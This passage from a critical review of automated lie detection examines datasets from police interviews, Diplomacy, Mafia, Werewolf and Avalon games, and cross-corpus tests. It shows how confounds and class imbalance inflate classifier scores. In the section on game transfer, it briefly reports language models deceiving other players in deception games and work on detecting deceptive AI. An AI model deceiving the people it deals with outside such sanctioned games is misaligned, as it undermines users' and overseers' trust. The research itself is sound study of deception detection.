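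Researchers can also use police records to label parts of what a person says as true or false. SpeeD's *Paralinguistic Datasets* (2024) describes about five hours of speech from Romanian police interviews with suspects, witnesses and others. The researchers compared the recordings with the case material and judged 39.5 per cent of the speech to be false. This method avoids labelling everything a guilty person says as a lie, but the dataset has only 20 speakers, so a test on new people would be even less precise than one on the 59 people in the American clips.

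## Lies in online games and negotiations

Researchers can use games such as Diplomacy, Mafia and Werewolf to study lies that people chose to tell. The rules permit lying, a good lie can win the game, and online versions keep every message. Researchers don't have to instruct anyone to lie, as in most experiments, or infer from a verdict who lied, as with court recordings. Although players know that somebody is probably lying to them, these lies count as deception because players don't know when it is happening and the liar wants to be believed. However, players who believe a lie risk losing only a game, and they may be warier than people are elsewhere.

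Some game datasets label each message as a lie or not. Others label each player by the side the rules put them on, and apply that label to everything the player wrote. Diplomacy has no deceptive side, so researchers have to find out which messages were lies. In Mafia and Werewolf, a secret minority works against everyone else, and the game's records show who belonged to it.

### Diplomacy and its rare lies

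In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and try to capture 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn they negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all reveal their orders at once, which don't have to match what they promised.

Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected 17,289 messages from twelve games. Senders marked whether each message was truthful or a lie, and receivers marked whether they believed it. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, count 842 messages that senders marked as lies. Many of the lies look like ordinary planning. In one, Russia tells Turkey that it will move its unit in Ukraine to Galicia and asks for support, in words that an honest player could also have used.

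A model that never predicts a lie would label 16,447 of the 17,289 Diplomacy messages correctly. Its accuracy would be 95.1 per cent, but it would find none of the 842 lies. Its F1 would be 0 for lies and 0.975 for truthful messages, which average to 0.49. Researchers usually report this average, called macro F1, for Diplomacy, so a score of 0.49 doesn't show that a model can detect lies.

Several published models score close to that. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) compares seven models, six of which appear below alongside the constant guess. Most of them combine BERT with an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence in order.

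| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 0.39 |
| Never predicts a lie | 0.49 |
| BERT and LSTM, with measures of each player's power | 0.49 |
| BERT and LSTM, with lies repeated in the training data | 0.51 |
| BERT and LSTM, with game information | 0.55 |
| BERT and LSTM, with game information and linguistic cues | 0.55 |
| PU-Lie | 0.60 |

The game information included the season and the difference between players' scores. It seems to have helped a little, but the table has no otherwise identical model without it for comparison. Kuwar and colleagues describe a marginal improvement from adding pronouns, hedging words and sentiment, but their reported score fell from 0.547 to 0.545.

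PU-Lie treats the marked lies as certain and every other message as unlabelled, which allows for lies that senders failed to mark. It also uses a cut-off tuned to catch more lies. The paper mentions this tuning only for PU-Lie, so the cut-off may explain some of the model's lead. PU-Lie's macro F1 of 0.60 probably means an F1 between 0.2 and 0.3 for lies.

Peskov and colleagues found that a model using the earlier conversation and the balance of power between the two players spotted lies nearly as well as the players receiving the messages. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 915 messages sent to or by the winner of one game. The receivers' F1 for lies was 0.25 and the model's was 0.32. At the usual rate of lying, these messages would contain only about 45 lies, so the model's lead could easily be due to chance.

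*Box of Lies* (Soldner, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea, 2019) used 25 videos of a television game in which one player describes an object hidden in a box and the other guesses whether the description is true. Its best classifier, which combined words with facial behaviour and other cues, was 69 per cent accurate. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) reports accuracies of 66 per cent for language alone and 55 per cent for human judges. It also reports that 65 per cent of the answers were deceptive, so calling every answer deceptive would have been about as accurate as the language classifier.

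### What a Mafia player's label covers

In the game Mafia, the mafia players know one another, while the townsfolk know only their own roles. Everyone discusses whom to vote out, and the mafia try to avoid suspicion. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) has 9,676 documents from 685 games played on a forum where each round of discussion usually lasts two weeks. Each document contains one player's posts and is labelled with that player's role.

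The game assigns roles at random, so the same person can be mafia in one game and town in another. Recognising the writer should therefore not help a classifier much, unlike recognising the speaker in the courtroom clips.

But the deceptive label also covers mafia members' true statements, and later work has kept this kind of label. *Putting the Con in Context* (2022) predicts players' roles from what they say during the day, and *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), which studies games played by language models, defines everything a mafia player says as a lie.

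A classifier trained on such labels can learn anything that differs between the two roles. De Ruiter and Kachergis looked for several of these differences:

- Townsfolk who have been voted out usually go on talking until the moderator reveals their role, while mafia members often fall silent to protect their partners. The researchers deleted each player's last 24 hours of posts to remove this cue.
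- Mafia members were slightly more likely to drop out and be replaced, and replacements write distinctively because they comment on the whole game so far. Removing their documents did not lower the classifier's score.
- On some other sites, a townsperson with a special role can announce it and be believed if nobody else claims it. A classifier could learn to recognise these announcements. This kind of proof was rare on Mafiascum, and a check of five games found none.
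- Mafia members wrote longer messages but posted less often. They may have been waiting to hear an honest opinion first, or may just have enjoyed the role less.

Some of the remaining difference between the mafia and the townsfolk comes from the mafia having a secret and a different goal. The townsfolk are trying to work out who is mafia, while the mafia already know and have to pretend to search. This difference may help to identify the mafia, but it would not help to judge whether a single statement is a lie when the speaker's role is already known.

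The classifier combined word embeddings with 20 chosen features, such as pronouns and sentence length, but it was weak, with an AUC of 0.59. For documents of at least 5,000 words, the AUC was 0.65. The abstract gives 0.68, which matches the results for documents of 5,000 to 8,999 words but not for longer ones. The researchers also tried to classify single posts but soon gave up because the results were unpromising.

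De Ruiter and Kachergis took 18 of their features from the cues that Hauch and colleagues had linked to lying. Only six differed significantly between the roles, and four of those differed in the opposite direction from the earlier findings. For example, mafia members used "but" more, although liars in the earlier studies had used such words less. A cue can fail to hold even within one forum. A Mafiascum user had found that new players who opened with a greeting to everyone were more often mafia, but de Ruiter and Kachergis could not reproduce this finding in their data, which came mostly from experienced players.

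Researchers can label single statements in these games if they know what each player knew. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,360 utterances from a short version of Werewolf this way in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*. They recorded by hand what each player had done in the secret night phase, and a language model then compared each utterance with the speaker's knowledge. An utterance is true if that knowledge implies it, false if that knowledge rules it out, and neutral otherwise. A villager's mistaken accusation is neutral because the villager is guessing, but a werewolf's claim to be a villager is false. People checked a fifth of the labels in one of the two collections of utterances and agreed with 96.6 per cent of those they checked.

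Under these labels, most utterances made no claim that could be checked. Experienced players' claims about their own identity were false 52 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for novices. A role label can therefore hide large differences in how much players with the same role lie.

### Promises, interests and later actions

A classifier that reads one hotel review has only the text of that review. A conversation also includes the speaker's earlier statements, which a later one may contradict. A game usually also provides a record of what the speaker did next, and its rules show what each side stood to gain.

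Wongkamjan and colleagues used the players' interests to look for Diplomacy offers that are too good to be true. Their program extracts the moves proposed in a message and passes them to part of Cicero, Meta's program that plays Diplomacy at a human level. Cicero estimates how well each player would do if both made particular moves.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to send an army north and promises to guard Italy's border, but may attack instead. The scores below are invented estimates of how well each player would do.

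| Italy's move | Austria's move | Italy's score | Austria's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes north as asked | Guards the border | 30 | not needed |
| Keeps to its own plan | Guards the border | 24 | not needed |
| Goes north as asked | Attacks | 12 | 35 |
| Keeps to its own plan | Attacks | not needed | 22 |

The program calculates three differences:

- **Bait** is what Italy gains by accepting if Austria keeps its word: 30 − 24 = 6.
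- **Switch** is what Italy loses if it accepts and Austria breaks its word: 30 − 12 = 18.
- **Edge** is what Austria gains when Italy accepts and Austria attacks: 35 − 22 = 13.

The program has no access to either player's real plan, so it uses likely moves instead. A small neural network combines the three numbers with a BERT embedding of the message. The researchers compared it with Peskov's model and a small version of Llama 3 on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. Llama received the board position and the moves that Cicero expected the sender to make.

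| System | Precision | Recall | F1 for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama, comparing promised moves with expected ones | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Peskov's model, with context and power | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| Message with bait, switch and edge | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| The same, with proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 | 0.457 |

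The new system flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, and in 41 of those it found no proposed move to evaluate. Only about a third of the lies in the dataset mention moves such as "support" or "attack", so this method can't address most of them. Llama flagged nearly half of all messages when prompted directly. It often labeled a proposal a lie because Cicero predicted different orders, although a player usually has many reasonable options.

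The system's one false alarm was a German promise to Russia, which Germany kept even though it could have gained by breaking it. The three numbers measure the opportunity and temptation to deceive, so the sender may still be honest.

The precision of 0.95 is uncertain. It is based on only 20 flags, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.99. The training and test messages also came from the same twelve games, so the classifier may have seen other messages from the same quarrel during training. The comparison does not include the same network without the three numbers, so their contribution can't be determined from it.

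A second test used other Diplomacy games, played by people and Cicero. The system flagged 1.4 per cent of messages, and human reviewers judged 73 per cent of these flags correct. These games had no lie labels, so the reviewers compared what the sender had promised with the orders the sender then gave.

A broken promise is evidence of a lie but doesn't prove one, because a player may mean to help and then change plans after hearing from someone else. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) therefore treats broken commitments and lies as overlapping but distinct. Some top players deceive others without saying anything untrue. A player may also make a promise sincerely, break it, and then lie by claiming to have typed the order wrongly.

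Banerjee and colleagues also used later orders. They gave GPT-3 the board, the conversation and each country's submitted orders, and asked which messages were lies. GPT-4 then commented on the answers and revised them. On the 915 messages from one game, this method had an F1 for lies of about 0.30, compared with about 0.22 when GPT-4 answered directly. That is close to the 0.32 of Peskov's model, and the method needed no training examples. The comparison with the receivers, who scored 0.25, favours the language models because the receivers had to judge each message before they could see the orders. Because the method needs those orders, it can't warn a player in time, though it can help to study a finished game.

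Later actions can be misleading evidence of a lie. In one example, France told England that Germany had offered to send a fleet to the North Sea if France left Munich. GPT-4 flagged the message as a possible lie because the fleet went to Belgium instead. France had lied, but GPT-4's reasoning was poor. The fleet's move did not show what Germany had told France, and France had itself warned that the offer was probably false.

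The earlier conversation seems to matter in Werewolf too. When Kang and colleagues withheld it from GPT-4o mini, a model that is now old, accuracy on statements that were either true or false fell from 39.4 to 13.4 per cent. These percentages fit a total of 127 statements, with correct answers falling from about 50 to 17. However, accuracy over all utterances rose from 66.3 to 72.2 per cent, probably because the model called more statements neutral, which is usually right in this game. The drop therefore probably reflects more than a loss of skill at telling truths from lies.

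A single score can be misleading. Llama 3, another model in that study, had the highest accuracy on the true and false statements from one collection, 68.5 per cent, but its F1 for false statements was zero because it did not correctly identify any lies.

### From one game to another

Language models now play these games too, and all the models tested in *Four Bridges* (2026) deceived other players at least sometimes. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write the discussions for 250 games of Avalon, in which teams go on missions that evil players can secretly sabotage. They then trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, on these discussions to name the two evil players among four suspects.

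Mission results can prove that a player is evil. If a loyal player goes on a mission with one partner and somebody sabotages it, the partner must be evil. But mission results alone identified both evil players in only 12 of the 250 games, so a detector usually had to use the discussion as well.

The best detector named exactly the right pair in 18 of 25 new machine-written games, compared with 12 for the same model before training. In 20 games played by people, it named the right pair in 7, compared with 4 before training, but the untrained model had reached 8 with a differently worded prompt. Training did raise the F1 score of the detector's guesses across all rounds of the human games, from 0.43 to 0.58.

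The smaller gain on human games could have several causes. The models that wrote the training discussions were given each player's role, tactic and skill, which may have made the signs of deception more regular than in human conversation. The human games also had six players and extra roles, so the detector had to choose from five suspects. The result may also partly reflect chance, because the researchers trained this version only once, and the versions they trained three times varied a good deal between runs.

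*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that whether lying helps a player in Werewolf depends heavily on the player's role, and suggests testing detectors on related games to see whether they have learned more than this link between role and lying. None of the Diplomacy, Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon studies from 2024 to 2026 described here trained a detector on one game and tested it on another. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested only on other Diplomacy games, and Saad and colleagues list Werewolf as future work. Velutharambath and Klinger did include game datasets in their cross-corpus tests, where some classifiers had an F1 of zero, the same as a model that never predicts a lie.

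## Tests on new topics and new datasets

A classifier can fail on new texts because they differ from its training texts in topic, writer, collection method or kind of lie. Each of the usual test designs changes some of these and keeps the rest the same.

| Test design | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen texts from the same dataset | The texts, and sometimes the writers | Topic, collection method and kind of lie |
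| Unseen topic | The topic | Collection method, and usually the kind of lie |
| Train on all datasets but one, test on that one | Whatever is peculiar to the dataset left out | Whatever it shares with any of the others |
| Train on one dataset, test on another | Every difference between the two | Whatever the two share |
| Unseen kind of lie, culture or language | How and why people lie, or how they normally write | Ideally, everything else |

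The designs run roughly from easiest to hardest. For classifiers trained on fake hotel reviews that people were paid to write, changing the topic to restaurants reduced performance far less than changing the source to Yelp.

A good score on an unseen topic shows that the classifier does not depend on topic words alone, but it doesn't rule out a confound that affects the whole collection. A good score on a separately collected dataset rules out any confound that the two datasets don't share, though many datasets share confounds. For example, if both consist of real reviews from websites and fake ones by paid writers, a classifier that recognises paid writers will do well on both.

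When a classifier does badly in a cross-corpus test, the researcher can't tell which of the many differences between the corpora caused the failure. The classifier may still score lies higher than truths but have its cut-off in the wrong place. AUC would show this, but the studies below mostly report accuracy or F1.

Holding out writers is a separate precaution from holding out topics. *DecOp* (2020) describes a collection of 5,000 true and false opinions, spread evenly over five topics and two languages, English and Italian. A researcher who trains and tests on one topic in one language has only 500 opinions. Pooling the five topics in that language and holding out some of the writers for testing would give the classifier up to five times as much training data, but the training data would include every topic in the test. The classifier could score much higher, but its score would not be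 evidence of transfer to a new topic.

### New topics

Newman and colleagues made an early attempt to test lie classifiers on new topics and datasets by fitting each equation to four studies and trying it on the fifth.

| Study left out | Statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Views on abortion, filmed | 202 | 59% |
| Views on abortion, typed | 88 | 59% |
| Views on abortion, handwritten | 110 | 67% |
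| Feelings about friends, filmed | 108 | 53% |
| Denials of a staged theft, filmed | 60 | 48% |

The equations beat chance only on the three abortion studies. When one of these was left out, the other two were among the four training studies, so the results show transfer between speech, typing and handwriting but not to a new topic. The remaining two studies tested new topics, but they were small. With 60 statements, an accuracy of 48 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the test could have missed a modest ability to transfer.

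Newman and colleagues' five equations agreed closely, which the researchers found somewhat reassuring. But any two equations shared three of their four training studies, so they would have agreed closely anyway.

Even the abortion results may have little to do with lying. About 74 per cent of the students in those studies were pro-choice. Each student argued once for their own view and once against it, so most pro-choice statements were true and most pro-life statements were false. A program that called every pro-choice statement truthful would have been right about 74 per cent of the time, more often than any of the equations. Newman and colleagues had removed words about death and religion, but the two positions may also differ in smaller words such as pronouns. Liars used "she" and "they" less, an unexpected result that Newman and colleagues suspect comes from the topic, since people who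 discuss abortion have to talk about women.

Mihalcea and Strapparava (2009), in *The Lie Detector*, tested new topics more directly. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write short essays on abortion, the death penalty and their best friend, and collected 100 true and 100 false essays on each. For the false friendship essays, workers described someone they couldn't stand as if that person were their best friend. The table shows the results for a naive Bayes classifier.

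| Topic tested | Trained on the same topic | Trained on the other two topics |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Death penalty | 67.4% | 58.7% |
| Best friend | 75.0% | 58.7% |
| Average | 70.8% | 59.8% |

On a new topic, the classifier lost slightly more than half of its advantage over chance, although it had about twice as many training essays. The accuracy of a support vector machine fell further, from 70.1 to 57.8 per cent. Mihalcea and Strapparava conclude that the classifiers had learned signs of lying that do not depend on the topic.

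An average of 59.8 per cent over 600 essays is too high to be luck, so something carried over between topics, though it may not have been a sign of lying. Words about religion and death, such as "god", "sin" and "die", were 1.71 times as common in the false essays as in the true ones. If most of these workers were pro-choice, like Newman's students, many of their false essays would have been pro-life, and the same words could easily come up in essays about executions. This explanation doesn't work as well for the essays on friendship, where naive Bayes still did somewhat better than chance.

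Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea (2014), in *Cross-cultural Deception Detection*, repeated the exercise with writers in the United States, India and Mexico. A support vector machine that counted single words had these average accuracies:

| Writers | Trained on the same topic | Trained on the other two topics |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 65.5% | 72.8% |
| India | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Mexico | 58.0% | 57.2% |

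Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea conclude that their classifiers are not sensitive to the topic. The Indian and Mexican results support this only weakly, because a classifier that starts at 55 per cent accuracy is already close to chance and can't get much worse on a new topic.

The American results are strange because accuracy on abortion was higher with training on the other two topics (80.4 per cent) than with training on abortion itself (63.8 per cent). Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea attribute this to the larger amount of training data, but more data did not prevent a large drop in accuracy in the 2009 study. Cross-validation may also have lowered the same-topic scores by putting a person's true and false essays in different folds, as probably happened with the Boulder corpus.

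There may also be a mistake in the data. The paper describes 200 essays per topic, so each essay should count for half a percentage point, but none of the three American scores on new topics (80.36, 60.78 and 77.23 per cent) is a multiple of that. The test sets must therefore have differed from those described. Until somebody explains the figures, the 2009 results are the better guide to how much accuracy falls on a new topic.

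### New cultures and languages

Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea also trained classifiers on essays from one country and tested them on essays from another. To compare words across languages, they machine-translated the English essays into Spanish. LIWC requires no translation because it has English and Spanish dictionaries with the same categories. The last column uses only LIWC's linguistic categories, such as pronouns and verb tenses.

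| Trained on | Tested on | Single words | All LIWC categories | Linguistic categories only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | India | 56.0% | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| India | United States | 54.1% | 52.5% | 60.9% |
| United States | Mexico | 62.1% | 61.3% | 64.9% |
| India | Mexico | 57.8% | 54.7% | 59.3% |

The linguistic categories did best in all four comparisons, so their advantage is unlikely to be luck. This fits the old hope that small grammatical words could be used to detect lies on any topic.

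Essay length is another possible explanation. In all three countries the false essays were shorter, with an average of 62 words against 81 for the true ones. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea describe their LIWC features as total counts. Longer essays contain more pronouns and verbs, so a classifier with these counts could have used length as a cue in every country. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea see the shorter false essays as a sign that lying is difficult, but every writer produced the true essay first and may have been tired of the subject by the second. Asking half of the writers to lie first would have separated these two explanations.

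People are also worse at judging whether someone from another culture is lying. Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues (2021), in *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension*, list three experiments in which accuracy was 56, 54 and 59 per cent within a culture and 49, 51 and 51 per cent across cultures. One proposed reason is that people suspect anyone who breaks their own norms of conversation. A classifier trained on writing from one country might similarly mistake a normal way of writing elsewhere for a sign of lying.

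Some cues seem to depend on culture. Papantoniou and colleagues describe a study by Taylor and others of 320 people in North West England. When they lied, White British and White European participants used "I" and similar words less and third-person pronouns more. Black African and South Asian participants did the opposite. A classifier trained on either group would have learned a rule about pronouns that was backwards for the other, even though everyone wrote in English.

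Changing the language causes further problems. Spanish, Italian, Greek and Romanian speakers often leave out the pronoun because the verb already shows who is speaking, so a low count of "I" is a weaker cue to lying in those languages. Russian and Polish have no articles to count. Papantoniou and colleagues trained logistic regression and BERT models on eleven datasets from six countries and five languages, and concluded that no single approach would work for all of them. *Automatic Detection of Cross-language Verbal Deception* (2020) reports more promising results for English and Italian, using true and false opinions on five topics. Cues linked to mental effort differed between true and false opinions in the same direction in both languages, and classifiers did well on new topics and across languages, with a few exceptions. However, this was a fairly easy test because the English and Italian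 opinions were written to similar instructions.

### Fourteen datasets tested against one another

Velutharambath and Klinger ran the broadest of these cross-corpus tests. They used 14 English datasets: five of reviews, four of games, two of opinion essays, two of filmed interviews or testimony, and one of single sentences on any subject. Together the datasets contain 164,085 texts, but 72 per cent come from one set of online reviews.

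The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, separately on each of 14 datasets and tested each resulting classifier on all 14. This gave 196 results, 14 in-domain and 182 cross-corpus. They used ten-fold cross-validation for the in-domain results and tested the classifiers trained on other datasets on the same ten subsets. They did not adjust the training to suit each dataset, so a specialist could probably have raised many of the scores.

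Most classifiers did best on the dataset they were trained on. They transferred better between similar datasets, such as the two collections of opinion essays or the two of Amazon book reviews. The book reviews are not a fully independent test, though, because the two collections share 62 reviews, about a quarter of the smaller one. Velutharambath and Klinger do not mention removing these duplicates.

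The main results are F1 scores for the deceptive class, which depend heavily on the share of test texts that are lies. The table below gives the F1 score from labeling every text deceptive.

| Test dataset | Share of texts that are deceptive | F1 of the constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy messages | 5% | 0.10 |
| Large set of online reviews | 14% | 0.25 |
| Mafiascum documents | 23% | 0.38 |
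| Ott's hotel reviews, and seven other balanced datasets | 50% | 0.67 |
| *Bluff the Listener*, a radio game | 67% | 0.80 |
| Boulder corpus, by Salvetti's count | 70% | 0.82 |
| *Box of Lies*, the television game | 80% | 0.89 |

It is therefore fair to compare classifiers on the same dataset, but not one classifier's scores on different datasets. Velutharambath and Klinger attribute the very high scores on *Box of Lies* to its many deceptive answers.

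Two results that look like successes are below the score from a constant guess, which gives every text the same label. A classifier trained on the Boulder corpus had an F1 of 0.66 on the hotel reviews, where the constant guess gets 0.67. A classifier trained on the hotel reviews had an F1 of 0.76 on the Boulder corpus, where the constant guess gets 0.82. The 0.76 would be impressive only if the swapped class counts in Velutharambath and Klinger's table were right, because the constant guess would then get 0.46.

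The swap is very probably a slip. An F1 of 0.76 is about what a classifier would score if it had learned to recognise paid workers. Paid workers wrote only the fakes in the hotel data but every review in the Boulder corpus, so such a classifier would call most of the Boulder reviews deceptive and score close to a constant guess of "deceptive". Confirming this would require the number of reviews that the classifier called deceptive, because the published scores are not enough.

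Velutharambath and Klinger attribute the scores of zero to training data in which most texts are truthful, which led the classifiers to favour that label. The accuracies they report on Mafiascum and Diplomacy, 77 and 95 per cent, match the shares of truthful texts in those datasets. The classifiers had apparently stopped predicting lies, so the zeros are poor evidence about transfer. Document length was also a problem in Mafiascum, because RoBERTa can process only about a tenth of an average document.

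At least one classifier trained on a different dataset matched the in-domain classifier, or beat it by up to 0.04, on each of the court clips, the single sentences and a set of interviews from Miami University. This may not mean that signs of lying transfer to these datasets, because all three are balanced, and any classifier that calls nearly everything deceptive gets about 0.67 on them. The in-domain classifiers may also have learned very little, especially from the 121 court clips.

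The grid as a whole still supports Velutharambath and Klinger's conclusion that transfer between unlike datasets is poor. It can't show how poor, because the F1 scores depend on how often a classifier uses the deceptive label as well as on what it has learned about lies. Reporting AUC, or the average F1 of both classes, would have separated the two.

### Cues that change direction

A classifier can't transfer if the cues it has learned point the other way in the new dataset. Velutharambath and Klinger looked for such changes by correlating LIWC measures with the labels in each of the 14 datasets. A correlation of 0 means that a measure has no linear link to lying, and 1 or −1 means that it gives the label away completely. They found no measure that was a consistent sign of truth or deception across the datasets. Several switched sides:

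| Measure | Higher in truthful texts | Higher in deceptive texts |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "me" and "my" | Older Amazon book reviews (0.39); American and Indian essays (0.13) | Hotel reviews (0.33); DecOp opinions (0.30) |
| Length of the text | DecOp opinions (0.25); American and Indian essays (0.22) | *Bluff the Listener* (0.21); Diplomacy (0.10) |
| Words about thinking | *Bluff the Listener* (0.17) | Court clips (0.28) |

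The conflicting results for "I" in the two collections of essays are the most surprising, because DecOp follows Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea's method, both collections include opinions on abortion, and paid workers wrote nearly the same kind of text in each. Unlike DecOp, the other collection has essays about best friends, which may explain part of the difference, because people writing about a real friend have more reason to mention themselves. The results for "I" also conflict between the two collections of Amazon book reviews. Papantoniou and colleagues found pronouns to be among the steadier cues within a language, but this larger set of English datasets does not support that.

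Yeh and Ku (2021), in *Lying Through One's Teeth*, offer explanations for some of the reversals. They studied seven datasets. Velutharambath and Klinger later used six of them, including the court clips. The seventh, LIAR, contains politicians' statements rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact. For each LIWC category, Yeh and Ku divided its share of the words in the lies by its share in the truths, and they called the category strong if the result was at least 1.2 or at most 0.8.

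Words of togetherness, such as "we" and "friend", were a strong sign of lying in Diplomacy but of truth in the court clips and the Miami interviews. Yeh and Ku point out that Diplomacy players tend to deceive their allies, so the lies are accompanied by talk of friendship. Words that draw distinctions, such as "but" and "or", were a sign of truth among the politicians and of lying in the court clips and *Box of Lies*. Speakers used different words from that category in different settings, so a single LIWC percentage combined several habits. The politicians' statements are also hard to compare with the other datasets because a fact-checker can establish that a claim is false but not that the speaker knew it.

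Yeh and Ku then trained three kinds of neural network on each dataset and measured how far F1 fell on the others. F1 fell less for networks trained on datasets with many strong categories, and some of these networks scored higher on other datasets than on their own. They therefore recommend training on datasets with many strong categories, which they found mostly in recordings of speech.

There are two reasons to doubt this advice. An F1 score can rise on a new dataset just because that dataset contains more lies, as the constant guess shows. Small datasets also produce strong categories by luck. *Box of Lies* had 44 strong categories out of 52, while Mafiascum, with thousands of times as many words, had none. The truthful answers in *Box of Lies* total only about 1,200 words, so a category that makes up 1 per cent of them appears about 12 times. It could easily have appeared 9 or 15 times,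 enough of a difference to make an ordinary category look strong. Luck must account for some of the 44 strong categories, though it is unlikely to account for all of them.

In the same study, Yeh and Ku trained each network 50 times, changing only the random starting point, and counted how many test texts were labelled as lies in some runs and truthful in others. This happened to every text when the networks were trained on the Miami interviews, and also with one of the three kinds of network trained on the court clips. A single result for a classifier trained on a few hundred texts may therefore depend as much on the starting point as on the data, and most cross-corpus figures in this field come from one or a few training runs.

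### The average over thousands of models

Loconte and colleagues, who provide the best overall view, pooled 161 reports and found an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 71.2 to 77.4 per cent. That interval is for the average and is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular classifier, because they estimate so much variation between reports and datasets that about two-thirds of results should fall between 54 and 88 per cent, even on balanced data.

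The review describes 70 to 75 per cent accuracy as a ceiling, partly because methods in which people score statements by hand also average 70 or 71 per cent. The small gains from newer models support the idea that something other than the software limits accuracy. But the 70 to 75 per cent figure is an average, and many models score above it. Some of those higher scores come from confounds, and others may come from easier tasks. For instance, the review includes 24 reports on spam emails and text messages, which have little in common with a witness's denial.

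The researchers point out that checkable labels are scarce, some combinations of methods are rare, and some reports left out important details. They also could not test for publication bias, so unsuccessful classifiers that were never published may be missing. They mistakenly write that they excluded research on fake reviews, although 120 of the 289 reports are about them.

After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues estimated accuracy at 81.1 per cent in cross-validation and 76.4 per cent on a different dataset, a loss of 4.7 points. This loss looks far too small compared with the results of single studies. Newman's equations fell to chance on statements about friends and theft, and classifiers trained on fake hotel reviews written for pay fell from almost 90 per cent to about 53 per cent on Yelp reviews. Loconte and colleagues themselves cite studies in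 which classifiers trained on one kind of lie dropped to chance on another.

The two kinds of evidence can be reconciled, although the explanations below are an interpretation that nobody has tested on the pooled data.

The averages for cross-validation and for new datasets come partly from different studies. Suppose one team's classifier scores 60 per cent in cross-validation and is not tested on a new dataset. Another team's scores 90 per cent in cross-validation and 75 per cent on a new dataset. Both procedures then average 75 per cent, although the only classifier tested both ways lost 15 points. The statistical model reduces this problem by allowing for differences between reports and between datasets, and some reports used more than one procedure. But only 30 reports tested a model on a different dataset, compared with 100 that used cross-validation, and the teams that did so may differ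 from the rest in other ways.

A "different dataset" can also be very similar to the training data. A classifier trained on one set of paid hotel reviews and tested on another can still rely on the same confounds, as well as on any real signs of lying. Such pairs are probably common, because researchers heavily reuse a few datasets, especially Ott's hotel reviews. The average drop in performance would then combine small drops between similar datasets with large drops between dissimilar ones.

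Many classifiers start so close to chance that they cannot lose much accuracy. The one trained on Indian essays lost less than a point on new topics because it had been right only 54.7 per cent of the time to begin with. The naive Bayes classifier of 2009 started at 70.8 per cent and lost 11 points. Falling to chance would mean losing about 5 points for the first, 21 for the second and almost 40 for the hotel-review classifier. The average loss in points can therefore be small even if most classifiers lose nearly all their advantage over chance.

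## Methods meant to make classifiers transfer

### Masking topic words

A classifier trained on hotel reviews may rely on words like "spa" and "Hilton", which are no help with a review of a doctor. Masking hides such words before training, so the classifier has to use whatever the two subjects share. Sánchez-Junquera, Villaseñor-Pineda and colleagues (2020), in *Masking domain-specific information for cross-domain deception detection*, tried this on reviews of hotels, restaurants and doctors, and on essays about abortion, the death penalty and best friends. They compared the labelled training texts with unlabelled texts from the new domain and gave each word a score:

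score = log[ p × q / |p − q| ]

p is the share of training texts that contain the word, and q is the share of new texts that do. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. Words score highly if they are common in both domains and appear at similar rates. "My" appears in 62 per cent of the hotel reviews and 63 per cent of the doctor reviews, and ranks first. "Spa" appears in 64 hotel reviews and no doctor reviews, and ranks 2,381st.

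The researchers kept the top-ranked words and replaced the letters of all others with asterisks. They also hid numbers but left a symbol to show where each one had been. Part of a doctor review looks like this before and after masking:

| Words kept | Text |
|---|---|
| All | `I was able to attend a social event three weeks after surgery` |
| Top 1,000 | `I was able to ****** a ****** ***** +++++ weeks after *******` |
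| Top 400 | `I was able to ****** a ****** ***** +++++ ***** after *******` |

They then trained a naive Bayes classifier on four-character sequences from the masked texts of one domain and tested it on another. For comparison, they masked words that are rare in English generally, which requires no texts from the new domain. The table shows F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | No masking | Rare English words masked | Words chosen by comparing domains |
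|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Restaurants | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Hotels | Doctors | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Restaurants | Hotels | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Restaurants | Doctors | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Doctors | Restaurants | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Doctors | Hotels | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| One essay topic | Another (average of six pairs) | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Across all twelve pairs, masking raised the average F1 from 0.57 to 0.66. Almost half of the total gain came from the two classifiers trained on doctor reviews, whose F1 scores were very low without masking. Because 64 per cent of the doctor reviews were fake, these classifiers may have been labelling nearly everything deceptive, and masking may have partly corrected this.

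The scores are also hard to interpret because Sánchez-Junquera and colleagues do not specify which class their F1 covers. If it covers only the deceptive class, only the hotel-to-restaurant and restaurant-to-hotel classifiers beat always guessing "deceptive". They also chose the best number of words to keep for each pair by comparing results, which requires labels from the new domain. This selection probably inflated the scores a little, but masking helped over a wide range of settings.

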